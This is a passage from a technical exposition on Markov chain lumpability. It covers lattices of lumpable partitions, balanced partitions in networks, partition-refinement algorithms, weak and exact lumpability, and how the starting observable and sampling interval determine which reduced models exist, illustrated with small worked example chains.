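Suppose a modeller starts with a partition that is not lumpable and wants to make it lumpable with as little change as possible. Splitting blocks always leads to a unique answer, because the join of all the lumpable partitions finer than the starting one is lumpable. Merging blocks may not, because the common refinement of all the lumpable partitions coarser than the starting one may fail to be lumpable.

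The partition {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} shows the difference. The coarsest lumpable partition finer than it is the singleton partition. The lumpable partitions coarser than it are red, blue and the one-block partition. Neither red nor blue is finer than the other, so there is no finest lumpable coarsening. Someone who records both lamps and wants a lumpable description without splitting any block must give up one lamp, and the order does not determine which.

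This is the only one of the 52 partitions of the five states with two such candidates. For 34 of the others, the only lumpable partition that is coarser or equal is the one-block partition, so merging blocks until the partition is lumpable loses all the information. Another 16 have red or blue as their finest lumpable coarsening, eight each. The remaining one is the singleton partition, which is already lumpable.

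Lumping in stages can also rule out other lumpings. If Q is lumpable, P acts on W(Q) as the lumped matrix does, so the lumpings of the lumped chain are exactly the lumpable partitions of the original chain that are coarser than or equal to Q. Sequeira and colleagues recall the same result for networks. A modeller who lumps the five-state chain to the red lamp can then reach only the one-block partition, not the blue lamp. In the eight-state chain, lumping over {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5,8 | 6,7} leaves four of the original ten partitions available, namely that partition and three coarser ones. The order of lumping can therefore determine the final description, even if every stage satisfies the Kemeny–Snell condition exactly.

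### Balanced partitions in networks

Much of this lattice theory comes from research on synchrony. A coupled cell network is a set of dynamical systems, called cells, that influence one another through links. Standard examples include fireflies and lasers. Researchers want to know which groups of cells can stay synchronized because of their links, whatever equations govern the cells. Stewart (2007), in *The lattice of balanced equivalence relations of a coupled cell network*, recalls the theorem that these groupings are the balanced partitions, in which cells of the same block receive matching inputs from each block.

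If a network has one kind of cell and one kind of link, "matching" means that the numbers of inputs are equal. This is the Kemeny–Snell condition with numbers of links in place of probabilities. The arrows are reversed, because row i of the network's matrix lists the cells that influence cell i, while row i of P lists the states that can follow state i. If every cell has the same number of inputs, dividing the matrix by that number gives a transition matrix whose lumpable partitions are the network's balanced partitions.

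Stewart proved that the balanced partitions of any finite network, and of many infinite ones, form a complete lattice, meaning that every collection of them, even an infinite one, has a join and a meet. As with lumpable partitions, the join is the ordinary join of partitions, but the meet can differ from the ordinary one, because Stewart found two balanced relations whose intersection is not balanced. Each of these networks therefore has a unique coarsest balanced partition. Unlike the one-block partition of a Markov chain, this partition is informative if the network has several kinds of cell, because a balanced partition never puts cells of different kinds in the same block.

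Sequeira and colleagues show that when the cells may follow only certain equations, the synchrony patterns that every allowed equation preserves still form a lattice with the ordinary join. In the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, for example, cells in the same state have no effect on one another, and this permits synchrony patterns that are not balanced. *Invariant synchrony subspaces of sets of matrices* (2019) applies the invariance condition to several matrices at once. The counterpart for Markov chains is a machine with several settings, each with its own transition matrix. The partitions that are lumpable under every setting also form a lattice, because the join of two such partitions is lumpable for each matrix.

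One difference between the two theories can change the answer. Kamei and Cock study five coupled Lorenz systems (a standard chaotic model) with these link weights:

| Cell | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 | from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Network theorists treat different weights as different kinds of link, which makes {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} the only balanced partition apart from the singleton one. Every row of the weight matrix sums to 8, so dividing by 8 gives a transition matrix. Lumpability adds the weights as numbers, so 1 + 4 counts as equal to 2 + 3, and the chain has six lumpable partitions. The four additional ones are {1,2,3 | 4,5}, {1,2,5 | 3 | 4}, {1,3 | 2 | 4,5} and the one-block partition. Network theorists use the stricter rule because they want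 synchrony that persists when the strength of each kind of link changes. The four additional lumpings depend on numerical coincidences that such a change would usually destroy.

### The cost of the whole lattice

Kamei and Cock compute the whole lattice by brute force. Their program goes through all the partitions. For each one, it adds up the columns of the matrix within every block and checks whether the rows belonging to the same block are then equal. Their running times, on one processor of a 2008 desktop computer, grow along with the number of partitions:

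| Cells | Partitions | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115,975 | 20 seconds |
| 11 | 678,570 | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 4,213,597 | 15 minutes |
| 13 | 27,644,437 | under 2 hours |
| 14 | 190,899,322 | 12 hours |

Every other balanced partition is finer than the coarsest one, so finding the coarsest first can greatly shorten the search. With this shortcut, the search takes about ten minutes for a line of 40 cells with links in both directions. The shortcut doesn't help when the coarsest partition has only one block, as it does for any Markov chain. Kamei and Cock put the practical limit for such networks at about 15 cells.

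The program then orders the balanced partitions by recording which ones refine which and deleting every pair that has another balanced partition in between. The time for this step grows with the square of the number of balanced partitions. For a fully connected network of nine cells, in which all 21,147 partitions are balanced, it takes about ten minutes.

Later work has gone well beyond 15 cells. Neuberger, Sieben and Swift have published lists of balanced partitions for a 16 × 16 grid, which has 256 vertices, and for an 81-vertex graph based on the Sierpinski triangle. *Invariant Polydiagonal Subspaces of Matrices and Constraint Programming* (2024) uses constraint programming, a technique that discards partial solutions as soon as they break a condition, and reports running some of the calculations on a university computing cluster. But no algorithm can list all the lumpable partitions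 quickly in the worst case. Every partition is lumpable for a random walk on a complete graph, and with 20 states there are already too many to write down in a reasonable time.

Finding a single element of the lattice can take much less computation than finding the whole lattice. Stewart cites an algorithm by Aldis that finds the coarsest balanced partition in time that grows at most as the fourth power of the number of cells. The kinds of cell limit which cells this partition can merge, just as an observable limits which states of a Markov chain can be merged.

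## How the starting observable fixes the coarsest lumpable refinement

Most observables give a partition that is not lumpable. To get a Markov model that still shows the observable, an observer has to split blocks until the partition becomes lumpable. Every starting partition has exactly one coarsest lumpable refinement, which keeps the blocks as large as possible, and a computer can find it even for chains with millions of states. But this refinement depends on the starting partition, which the chain does not determine.

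### Why there is exactly one answer

A refinement of a partition Q is any partition finer than or equal to Q. Every Q has at least one lumpable refinement, the singleton partition. Let R(Q) be the join of all lumpable refinements of Q.

The reasoning that gave the meet of two lumpable partitions also shows that, for any Q, this join R(Q) is lumpable, refines Q, and is coarser than or equal to every other lumpable refinement of Q. R(Q) is therefore the coarsest lumpable refinement of Q. It is unique because any two such partitions would each be coarser than or equal to the other, and so would be equal.

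The same argument works for any condition that the singleton partition satisfies and joins preserve. Piazza and Rossi, in *Reasoning about Proportional Lumpability*, use it for proportional lumpability, a looser condition on continuous-time chains, where transitions have rates instead of probabilities. Two states in the same block may move into the other blocks at different rates, as long as one state's rates are all the same multiple of the other's. Their example is a machine with three parts that fail at different rates. The partition by number of working parts is not lumpable, because the rate of the next failure depends on which parts still work, but it is proportionally lumpable.

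The looser condition can give a much coarser partition for the same starting observable. If every state can move directly to every other, all two-block partitions satisfy the condition, so a two-state model is enough for a yes-or-no observable. That model describes the order in which the system visits the blocks, but not how long it stays in each.

### Splitting blocks step by step

The join is awkward to compute directly, because it requires a list of the lumpable refinements. Partition refinement finds R(Q) without one:

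1. Put all the blocks of Q on a list.
2. Take a block S off the list. This block is the splitter.
3. For each state i, calculate p(i, S), the total probability of moving from i into S.
4. Split every block whose states have different values of p(i, S), so that states stay together only if their values are equal. Put all the new blocks on the list in place of the old ones.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the list is empty.

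The algorithm never separates two states that share a block of R(Q). They start together because R(Q) is a refinement of Q. As long as the algorithm has not split any block of R(Q), the splitter S is a union of such blocks. Two states in the same block of R(Q) are equally likely to move into each block in this union, and therefore into S, so step 4 keeps them together. When the list is empty, no block can split any other, so the partition is lumpable. It is also a refinement of Q and at least as coarse as R(Q), so it must be R(Q). The result does not depend on the order in which blocks come off the list. Valmari and Franceschinis (2010), in *Simple O(m log n) Time Markov Chain Lumping*, reason similarly and point out that such a proof also establishes that the coarsest lumpable refinement exists, without using joins.

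The table shows four runs on the five-state chain. In the two-block starts, one block is again enough for the first check.

| Start | Splitter | Probability of entering it from states 1 to 5 | Partition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5} | {1,2,3,4,5} | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | unchanged |
| {1,2,3 \| 4,5} | {1,2,3} | .70, .70, .70, .30, .30 | unchanged |
| {3 \| 1,2,4,5} | {3} | .10, .40, .60, .10, .30 | {1,4 \| 2 \| 3 \| 5} |
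| | {2} | .30, .15, .05, .10, 0 | singletons |
| {5 \| 1,2,3,4} | {5} | .30, 0, .30, .30, .60 | {1,3,4 \| 2 \| 5} |
| | {2} | .30, .15, .05, .10, 0 | singletons |

The first two runs stop at once. In the third, the observer sees only whether the state is 3. States 1 and 4 both lead to state 3 with probability .10, so the first splitter does not separate them. But state 1 is more likely than state 4 to lead to state 2, from which the system often moves to 3. The probability of being in state 3 two steps later is .30 from state 1 and .24 from state 4, so the observer has to distinguish them to make a forecast. This observer needs all five states, as does one who sees only whether the state is 5. Neither can read the full state directly, so each would have to estimate it from past readings.

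Of the 52 possible starting partitions, 49 have the singleton partition as their coarsest lumpable refinement. The red partition refines only itself and the one-block partition. Since the one-block partition is already lumpable, it is its own coarsest lumpable refinement, so the red partition is the result only when it is also the start. The same holds for the blue partition.

The eight-state chain has more lumpings, so more starting observables lead to an intermediate one. The table below gives the number of starting observables that lead to each of its ten lumpings.

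| Coarsest lumpable refinement | Starting partitions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| the one-block partition | 1 |
| {1,2,3,4 \| 5,6,7,8} | 1 |
| each of the two three-block lumpings | 3 |
| {1,2 \| 3,4 \| 5,6 \| 7,8} | 7 |
| each of the four five-block lumpings | 47 |
| the singleton partition | 3,937 |

About 95 per cent of the 4,140 starting partitions still lead to the full chain. The rest lead to smaller models. For example, an observer who sees only whether the state is 1 gets {1 | 2 | 3,4 | 5,7 | 6,8}, while one who sees only whether it is 5 gets {1,4 | 2,3 | 5 | 6 | 7,8}. Both models have five states, but they pair the original states differently.

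The number of blocks in the coarsest lumpable refinement depends little on the number of values the observable takes. Consider a clock with twelve states that moves forward one hour at each step, and an observer who only hears whether its bell rings. If the bell rings only at twelve, the refinement needs twelve blocks, because each hour is a different distance from the next ring. Six blocks are enough if it rings at six and twelve, two if it rings at every even hour, and one if it rings every hour.

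### Fast versions

A simple version of the algorithm checks every block against every other. Dean and Givan (1997) note in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* that the number of these checks grows with the square of the number of blocks in the final partition. Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders (2003) gave a method in *Optimal state-space lumping in Markov chains* that runs in O(m log n) time, where n is the number of states and m the number of transitions with non-zero probability.

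The saving comes from using fewer splitters. Suppose a block B has already served as a splitter, and the algorithm later divides B into pieces. States in the same current block have equal probabilities of moving into B. If they also have equal probabilities of moving into every piece except one, they must agree on the last piece too, because the probabilities for the pieces add up to p(i, B). The algorithm can therefore skip the largest piece. Each time a state appears in a splitter again, the new splitter is at most half the size of the previous one that contained it, so each state appears in at most log₂ n + 1 splitters.

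This shortcut is valid only if B has already served as a splitter. Otherwise, every piece must go on the list. Valmari and Franceschinis found that this condition is missing from both the 2003 article and Derisavi's *Solution of Large Markov Models Using Lumping Techniques and Symbolic Data Structures* (2005). Programs written directly from either description therefore sometimes return a partition that is not lumpable. Valmari and Franceschinis corrected the description and simplified the method. Their version sets aside one value, which is the most common one if it occurs in more than half of the states, and sorts the rest in the ordinary way instead of storing probabilities in a special kind of search tree. Its running time is of order n + m log n.

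They tested their program on a laptop with chains generated from models that have many symmetries. It reduced a chain with 2,704,156 states and about 35 million transitions to 272 states in just under 14 minutes. A second program, which uses the symmetries directly, produced reduced chains of the same sizes. Of the six random graphs with 30,000 states for which they report times, four kept more than 29,900 states and two were reduced to a single state. This is roughly what one would expect if typical chains have only the trivial lumpings.

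*Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) reaches a similar time bound, (m + n) log n, with a general algorithm that covers both Markov chains and the colouring of graphs. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that any algorithm that splits blocks needs time of order n log n in the worst case, even for deterministic systems, so this approach leaves little room for improvement. The proof uses systems whose states are strings of k binary digits. The starting partition separates the strings only by their first digit, but the splitting has to continue until each of the 2^k strings is in its own block.

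### The refinement operator

R can be treated as an operator that takes any partition and returns a lumpable one. It has four properties:

- R(Q) is finer than or equal to Q.
- If Q is finer than S, then R(Q) is finer than or equal to R(S).
- Applying R a second time changes nothing, so R(R(Q)) = R(Q).
- R(Q) = Q exactly when Q is lumpable.

The second property holds because if Q is finer than S, then R(Q) is a lumpable refinement of S, and R(S) is the coarsest such refinement. The others follow directly from the definition.

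By the second property, a more detailed observable never leads to a coarser model, though it may lead to the same model or a much larger one. An observer who sees only the red lamp needs two states, and adding the blue lamp raises this to five. The five-state model already separates every state of the chain, so further instruments don't change it.

Sequeira and colleagues call the corresponding operator for networks the coarsest invariant refinement. The algorithm for computing it was originally used to find the coarsest balanced partition of a network, which amounts to starting from the partition that groups cells by type. That starting choice was easy to overlook, and later work pointed out that the algorithm accepts any starting partition.

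The coarsest lumpable refinement R(Q) depends only on the starting partition Q, not on the choice of splitters or the modeller's skill. Any lumpable partition can be the result, because the algorithm returns it unchanged when it is the starting partition. Modellers who start from the red and blue lamps therefore get the red and blue partitions respectively, and both have run the algorithm correctly. Running it again can't show which partition is better, since it returns both unchanged. Starting without an observable doesn't help either, because that means starting from the one-block partition, which the algorithm also returns.

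### Labels and rewards

Computer scientists who check the behaviour of probabilistic systems usually include the starting observable in the model. In 1991 Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation for systems in which a user chooses an action at each step. It is an equivalence relation that treats two states as equivalent only if, under every action, they have the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. A Markov chain has no choice of actions, so for a chain this is the lumpability condition.

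On its own, this definition allows all the states of a Markov chain to be equivalent, for the same reason that the one-block partition is lumpable. In Larsen and Skou's systems, some actions may be impossible in some states, and a user can notice this. For Markov chains, modellers instead attach labels to the states, such as "waiting" or "failed", and require equivalent states to have the same labels. The labels are an observable, and the largest equivalence that respects them is the coarsest lumpable refinement of the observable's partition. If all the labels are the same, all the states are equivalent. Some verification programs set the labels according to the property they are checking, so they may reduce the same system differently for different properties.

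In planning problems, rewards can determine the starting partition. At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action, which together with the present state determines the reward and the probabilities for the next state. Dean and Givan start from the partition that groups states with the same rewards and look for refinements that are lumpable under every action. They prove that solving the reduced process also solves the original one. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Matthew Greig compared several notions of equivalence for such processes and favoured this one.

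Dean and Givan describe the starting partition as a way to "encode certain basic distinctions among states". For example, a planner with a fixed goal might start by separating the states that meet the goal from those that don't. Any further distinctions follow from the transition probabilities.

They illustrate this with a process that has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and therefore eight states. The reward is 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The refinement has three blocks: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false. It ignores C because C has no influence on the future of A or B. If the reward depended on C instead, the refinement would ignore A, because A has no influence on the future of B or C. Two agents with these rewards would therefore need to track different variables, even though the transition probabilities are the same.

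In larger planning problems, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so programs describe blocks by logical formulas instead of listing their states. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest refinement is then NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist, even if the answer has a short description. One way around this is to consider only partitions that record some variables in full and ignore the rest. Each start still has a unique coarsest lumpable refinement of this kind, but it may have more blocks than the unrestricted one. In the three-variable example, it has four blocks, one for each combination of A and B.

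### Forecasting only the mean

An agent who wants to maximize expected reward needs only the mean of future rewards, not their whole distribution. Forecasting the mean can require much less information than a lumpable partition provides.

For a numerical observable f, the vector P^t f gives the expected value of f t steps ahead from each present state. If P^r f is the first vector in the sequence f, Pf, P²f, … that is a linear combination of the earlier ones, then the r vectors before it span the smallest invariant subspace that contains f. So r numbers are enough to forecast the mean of f at any later time.

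In the five-state chain, let f be the number of lamps that are on, with values (2, 2, 1, 1, 0). The first three vectors are

f = (2, 2, 1, 1, 0)

Pf = (1.3, 1.3, .8, .9, .4)

P²f = (.98, .98, .73, .82, .57)

and the next adds nothing new, because P³f = 1.9 P²f − 1.1 Pf + .2 f. So three numbers suffice. A convenient choice is the total probability, which is always 1, together with the probability r that the red lamp is on and the probability b that the blue lamp is on. One step later, r becomes .3 + .4r and b becomes .1 + .5b, and the mean number of lit lamps is r + b.

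For the same observable, partition refinement starts from {1,2 | 3,4 | 5} and ends with all five states separate. The splitter {5} separates states 1 and 2, which move into it with probabilities .30 and 0. The splitter {1,2} separates states 3 and 4, which move into it with probabilities .10 and .20.

The two methods differ because a lumpable partition must allow forecasts of the full distribution of f, not just its mean. The mean number of lit lamps one step later is 1.3 from both state 1 and state 2, but the probability that both lamps are on is .6 from state 1 and .3 from state 2. Forecasting the variance also requires forecasting f², whose values are (4, 4, 1, 1, 0). The smallest invariant subspace that contains f² has five dimensions, as many as there are states, so there is no reduction in dimension.

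An observer who knows the current block knows the value of every block-constant function, and therefore of every product of such functions. The functions that are constant on the blocks of the lumpable partition R(Q) form the smallest invariant subspace that contains the block-constant functions of Q and is closed under multiplication. Linear methods don't require closure under multiplication, so they need at most as many dimensions as R(Q) has blocks, and often fewer.

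Ovchinnikov, Pérez Verona and colleagues (2020), in *CLUE*, present a program that finds such reductions for systems of differential equations with polynomial terms, mainly models of chemical reactions in cells. They call the approach constrained linear lumping, because the user specifies which combinations of variables the reduced model must preserve. The program starts with these combinations, applies the matrices that describe the dynamics, and adds each result that is not a linear combination of what it already has. The method also works in discrete time. They compared it with a program that groups variables into blocks by partition refinement, starting both programs from the same observables:

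| Model | Original variables | Blocks of a partition | Linear combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein with 2 binding sites | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Protein with 8 binding sites | 65,538 | 167 | 6 |
| Receptor signalling | 213 | 66 | 4 |
| Bacterial signalling | 21 | 19 | 15 |

The protein models work much like the lamps. The partition has to record how many of a protein's sites are in each condition. Three of the six linear variables measure only the total concentration of sites in a given condition, so a protein with two such sites counts twice. The linear model is smaller but took longer to find, about 98 seconds for eight sites compared with under 4 for the partition.

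*Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) drops the requirement that the reduced model be a Markov chain. Its method builds a space by repeatedly applying the transition matrix, and any exact model it produces is as small as possible. The method finds usable reductions for some chains where a competing method finds none, but choosing the reduced model's size takes a lot of computing time.

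Linear lumping also leaves a choice of variables, which partitions do not, because the observable determines only the smallest invariant subspace. *Interpretable exact linear reductions via positivity* (2021) points out that applying any invertible matrix to the reduced variables gives another reduction of the same size. In the five-state chain, the probabilities r and b are easy to interpret, but the expected numbers of lit lamps now, one step ahead and two steps ahead carry the same information. In the two-site protein model, one of the six variables CLUE found was a difference between concentrations that, according to Ovchinnikov and colleagues, "escaped physical intelligibility".

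## How the starting distribution and the time step change which partitions pass

The Kemeny–Snell condition requires the block process to be Markov from every starting distribution. An observer who knows that the system has run for a long time can usually assume it is close to its stationary distribution, and only needs the block process to be Markov from there. More partitions may then pass, including {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} in the five-state chain. A partition can also fail for an observer who looks at every step but pass for one who looks at every second step.

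### Weak lumpability

Kemeny and Snell called a chain weakly lumpable with respect to a partition if, for at least one starting distribution, the block process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities at every step. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) assigns to each partition the set of starting distributions that meet this condition. The chain is weakly lumpable with respect to the partition when this set is not empty.

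Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, give a small example:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

The partition {1 | 2,3} is not lumpable, because the system can move to state 1 from state 3 but not from state 2. However, if the system starts in state 1, one step later it is in state 2 with probability 1/4 and in state 3 with probability 3/4. It then returns to state 1 at the next step with probability 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3. Otherwise it is in state 2, with probability 1/6, or state 3, with probability 1/2, which is again a ratio of 1 to 3. The ratio therefore never changes, and the probability of leaving {2,3} is 1/3 however long the system has been there. The partition fails for a start in state 2, because the system can't leave the block at the first step.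 It passes exactly when state 3 is three times as likely as state 2 at the start.

The same idea gives a general test, which assigns each block a probability distribution over its states, called its weights. Suppose that whenever the system starts in a block according to that block's weights, its next state follows the weights of whichever block it enters. The block process is then Markov from any start that follows the weights within each block. Ganguly, Petrov and Koeppl (2013), in *Markov chain aggregation and its applications to combinatorial reaction networks*, explain the condition backwards in time, as the requirement that the probability of having been in any given block one step ago is the same for every state in the current block. *Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) uses an equivalent condition because many of its chains are absorbing, and a result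 limited to the stationary distribution would be of no use for them.

This test is sufficient but not necessary. The red partition of the five-state chain works from every start, yet no choice of weights passes the test. Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux gave a necessary and sufficient condition in *Markov property for a function of a Markov chain* (2005). Let v be the row vector whose entry for state j is the probability that an observer gets a given sequence of readings and the chain is now in j. Each step multiplies v by P, and each reading sets the entries outside the observed block to zero. Let W be the smallest linear space that contains the starting distribution and is closed under both operations. The block process is Markov from that start exactly when, for every w in W whose entries sum to zero in each block, the entries of wP also sum to zero in each block.

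If two records end in the same block and we scale each of their vectors to sum to 1, the difference between the vectors sums to zero in every block. The criterion then implies that both records give the same forecast for the next block. In the three-state example, starting in state 1 gives a W with one dimension per block. The only vector in this W that sums to zero in every block is the zero vector, so the criterion holds automatically. For the red partition, W can be the whole space, and the criterion holds because all states in a block give the same forecast.

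W has at most n dimensions, so it is easy to test a given starting distribution. Finding all the starting distributions for which a partition passes is harder. Gerardo Rubino and Bruno Sericola published a finite characterization of weak lumpability in 1991, but Ganguly and colleagues say the recursive equations in this line of work can be hard to read.

For a regular chain, testing the stationary distribution is enough to tell whether a partition passes from at least one starting distribution. A chain is regular if, for some number of steps, the system can get from any state to any state in exactly that many steps. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) cites Kemeny and Snell's result that if a partition of a regular chain gives a Markov chain from some starting distribution, it also gives one from the stationary distribution, with the same transition probabilities.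 This is because an observer who starts recording later still sees a Markov chain with those probabilities, and by then the system is close to its stationary distribution.

The five-state chain is regular, so only the stationary start needs checking. From that start, the block process is Markov for five of the 52 partitions: the four lumpable ones and {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5}. An eigenvalue test rules out the other 47. It uses the matrix of average probabilities of moving between blocks in the stationary distribution. If the block process is Markov, every non-zero eigenvalue of this matrix is also an eigenvalue of P. For each of the 47 partitions, the matrix has a non-zero eigenvalue that P lacks.

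Weak lumpability is still exceptional. Geiger and Temmel (2012) report in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* that Gurvits and Ledoux showed that lumpable chains are nowhere dense, even if the block process may depend on several past readings. So a slight change to any chain can produce one that is not lumpable and remains so under any small enough further change.

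### More than one coarsest refinement

An observer who sees only whether the five-state chain is in state 3 must distinguish all five states to get a lumpable description. But if the chain starts in its stationary distribution, the partition {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} is enough. The same is true of 12 of the 52 starting partitions. In this chain, every starting partition still has a unique coarsest refinement among the five that pass.

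This uniqueness does not hold in general, as this four-state chain, made up for illustration, shows:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | .2 | .2 | .1 |
| 2 | .2 | .5 | .2 | .1 |
| 3 | 0 | .2 | .5 | .3 |
| 4 | .3 | .1 | .1 | .5 |

The columns also sum to 1, so all four states are equally likely in the stationary distribution. An observer might see only whether the state is 4.

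The partition {1,2 | 3 | 4} is lumpable, because states 1 and 2 both lead to {1,2} with probability .7, to 3 with probability .2 and to 4 with probability .1. The partition {1 | 2,3 | 4} is not lumpable, because state 2 leads to state 4 with probability .1 and state 3 leads there with probability .3. But states 2 and 3 each have incoming transition probabilities of .2 from state 1, .7 in total from {2,3}, and .1 from state 4. If they are equally likely at the start, they stay equally likely, so the block process is Markov when the chain starts from the stationary distribution.

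The only partition that is coarser than both of these and still separates state 4 from the rest is {1,2,3 | 4}, and it fails. The probability of moving to state 4 at the next step is .14 if the system has just left state 4, but .172 if the last two readings were both {1,2,3}. Since the partition fails from the stationary start, it fails from every other start.

So this observer has two three-state models to choose from, and neither refines the other. For lumpable partitions, the coarsest refinement is unique because the join is always lumpable. Here {1,2 | 3 | 4} passes because of the probabilities out of states 1 and 2, and {1 | 2,3 | 4} passes because of the probabilities into states 2 and 3, but their join has neither property. With weak lumpability, then, even fixing both the observable and the starting distribution may not determine which description to use.

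### Exact lumpability

A partition is exactly lumpable if any two states in the same block receive the same total probability from each block. That is, for all blocks A and B, the sum of p_ij over the states i in A is the same for every j in B. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) credits the idea to Peter Buchholz, whose 1994 article compared exact and ordinary lumpability, while *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* credits P. Schweitzer.

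For irreducible chains, in which every state can be reached from every other, Michel and Siegle prove that exact lumpability is the weights test with equal weights. If the states in each block are equally likely at the start, they remain so, and the block process is Markov. An observer can then recover each state's probability by dividing the block's probability by the number of states in the block. Ordinary lumpability doesn't allow this recovery because it doesn't restrict how probability is spread within a block. Ganguly and colleagues show that for irreducible, aperiodic chains, the recovered probabilities become accurate in the long run even if the starting distribution doesn't match the weights.

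Michel and Siegle call a partition strictly lumpable if it satisfies both conditions. The orbits of a symmetry group form such a partition, because a symmetry preserves the transition probabilities both into and out of states.

A stationary Markov chain run backwards is also a Markov chain, with transition probabilities p*_ij = π_j p_ji / π_i. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* proves that this reversal exchanges ordinary and exact lumpability if every state has positive stationary probability. Exact lumpability here uses the stationary weights within each block, which need not be equal. In the five-state chain, {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} is lumpable after reversal, but the red and blue partitions are not. The block processes of the red and blue partitions are still Markov in both directions if the chain is stationary, because reversing a Markov process preserves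 the Markov property.

### The coarsest exactly lumpable partition

Michel and Siegle prove that every chain has a unique coarsest exactly lumpable partition, and note that an earlier article had already shown this. Their proof uses the splitting procedure for ordinary lumpability, but with the probabilities into each state. Starting from the one-block partition, it separates two states if the probabilities into them from some current block have different sums, and repeats this until nothing changes. No step separates two states that share a block of any exactly lumpable partition, so the result is the coarsest one.

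For ordinary lumpability, the one-block partition never splits because every row of P sums to 1. The columns usually have different sums, so here the procedure can make progress without an observable. On the five-state chain it takes two rounds:

| Source of the probability | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 | into 4 | into 5 | Partition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all states | .6 | .6 | 1.5 | .8 | 1.5 | {1,2 \| 3,5 \| 4} |
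| {1,2} | .45 | .45 | .50 | .30 | .30 | {1,2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5} |

Columns 1 and 2 of the matrix are identical, so no further round can separate these states. The chain has only one other exactly lumpable partition, the singleton partition.

The lumped chain averages the rows of states 1 and 2:

| From | to {1,2} | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | .45 | .25 | .15 | .15 |
| 3 | .10 | .60 | 0 | .30 |
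| 4 | .20 | .10 | .40 | .30 |
| 5 | 0 | .30 | .10 | .60 |

If the system starts in state 1, the probability of staying in {1,2} at the first step is .60, so the first row of the table is wrong for that step. After that the table is correct, because states 1 and 2 are equally likely whatever came before. The block process is therefore Markov from the first step on, for any start. In Geiger and Temmel's terms, the partition is strongly 2-lumpable, meaning a single table of forecasts from the last two readings works for every start.

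For most exactly lumpable partitions, unequal starting weights within a block don't even out this quickly. The partition here is what Michel and Siegle call deflatable, meaning that the choice of state within a block doesn't depend on the previous state. Exact lumpability only requires every state in a block to receive the same total transition probability from any given block, so the weights can take many steps to even out.

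### Whether this partition is privileged

The procedure found {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} using only the transition matrix as input, but it gave the states within each block equal weights. The result therefore depends on how the modeller lists the states as well as on the chain.

Suppose a modeller splits state 1 into two versions, 1a and 1b. Whenever the system would enter state 1, it enters 1a with probability 1/3 and 1b with probability 2/3, and both versions then behave as state 1 did. The six column sums are now .3, .6, .9, 1.6, .8 and 1.8. These are all different, so the split leaves the singleton partition as the only exactly lumpable one. The split does not affect ordinary lumpability, so the red and blue partitions remain lumpable if 1a and 1b go in the same blocks as state 1 did.

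Weights of 1, 2 and 3 for states 1a, 1b and 2 would restore the merged block. However, if unequal weights are allowed, the one-block partition passes the test too. Michel and Siegle point out that it always passes when the weights are the stationary distribution. The coarsest partition that passes is then trivial, as it is under ordinary lumpability, so the modeller again has to supply an observable.

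An observable also makes it harder to find a partition with suitable weights. Michel and Siegle note that the usual refinement method fails when the weights are free, and they call finding such partitions efficiently an open problem. For an irreducible chain the weights must be the stationary ones, so a modeller who knows π can apply ordinary refinement to the reversed chain. But the modeller may have wanted the smaller chain in order to compute π.

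Even with equal weights, the result is often trivial. In a doubly stochastic chain, where both rows and columns sum to 1, the procedure stops at the one-block partition. The Ehrenfest urn with N balls is an example if each state records which urn every ball is in. Each possible move and its reverse have probability 1/N, so the matrix is symmetric. The number of balls in an urn is lumpable in both senses, but the procedure does not return it without an observable. In a typical chain, the column sums are all different, and the procedure returns the singleton partition. The result can be non-trivial only if at least two columns have the same sum but not all do.

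The partition {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5} also does not help to choose between the red and blue lamps, because it is finer than both of their partitions.

### Sampling the chain less often

If an observer reads the system only every k steps, the readings form a Markov chain with transition matrix P^k. The matrix form of the Kemeny–Snell condition implies that a partition that is lumpable for P is also lumpable for every power of P, but a partition can be lumpable for P^k for some k > 1 without being lumpable for P.

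Take four states that the system visits in a fixed cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1. For a deterministic chain, a partition is lumpable if all states in a block move to the same block. The number of lumpable partitions depends on the interval between readings:

| Readings | Non-trivial lumpable partitions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| every step | {1,3 \| 2,4} | 3 |
| every second step | {1,3 \| 2,4}, {1,2 \| 3,4}, {1,4 \| 2,3}, {1,3 \| 2 \| 4}, {1 \| 2,4 \| 3} | 7 |
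| every third step | {1,3 \| 2,4} | 3 |
| every fourth step | all 13 | 15 |

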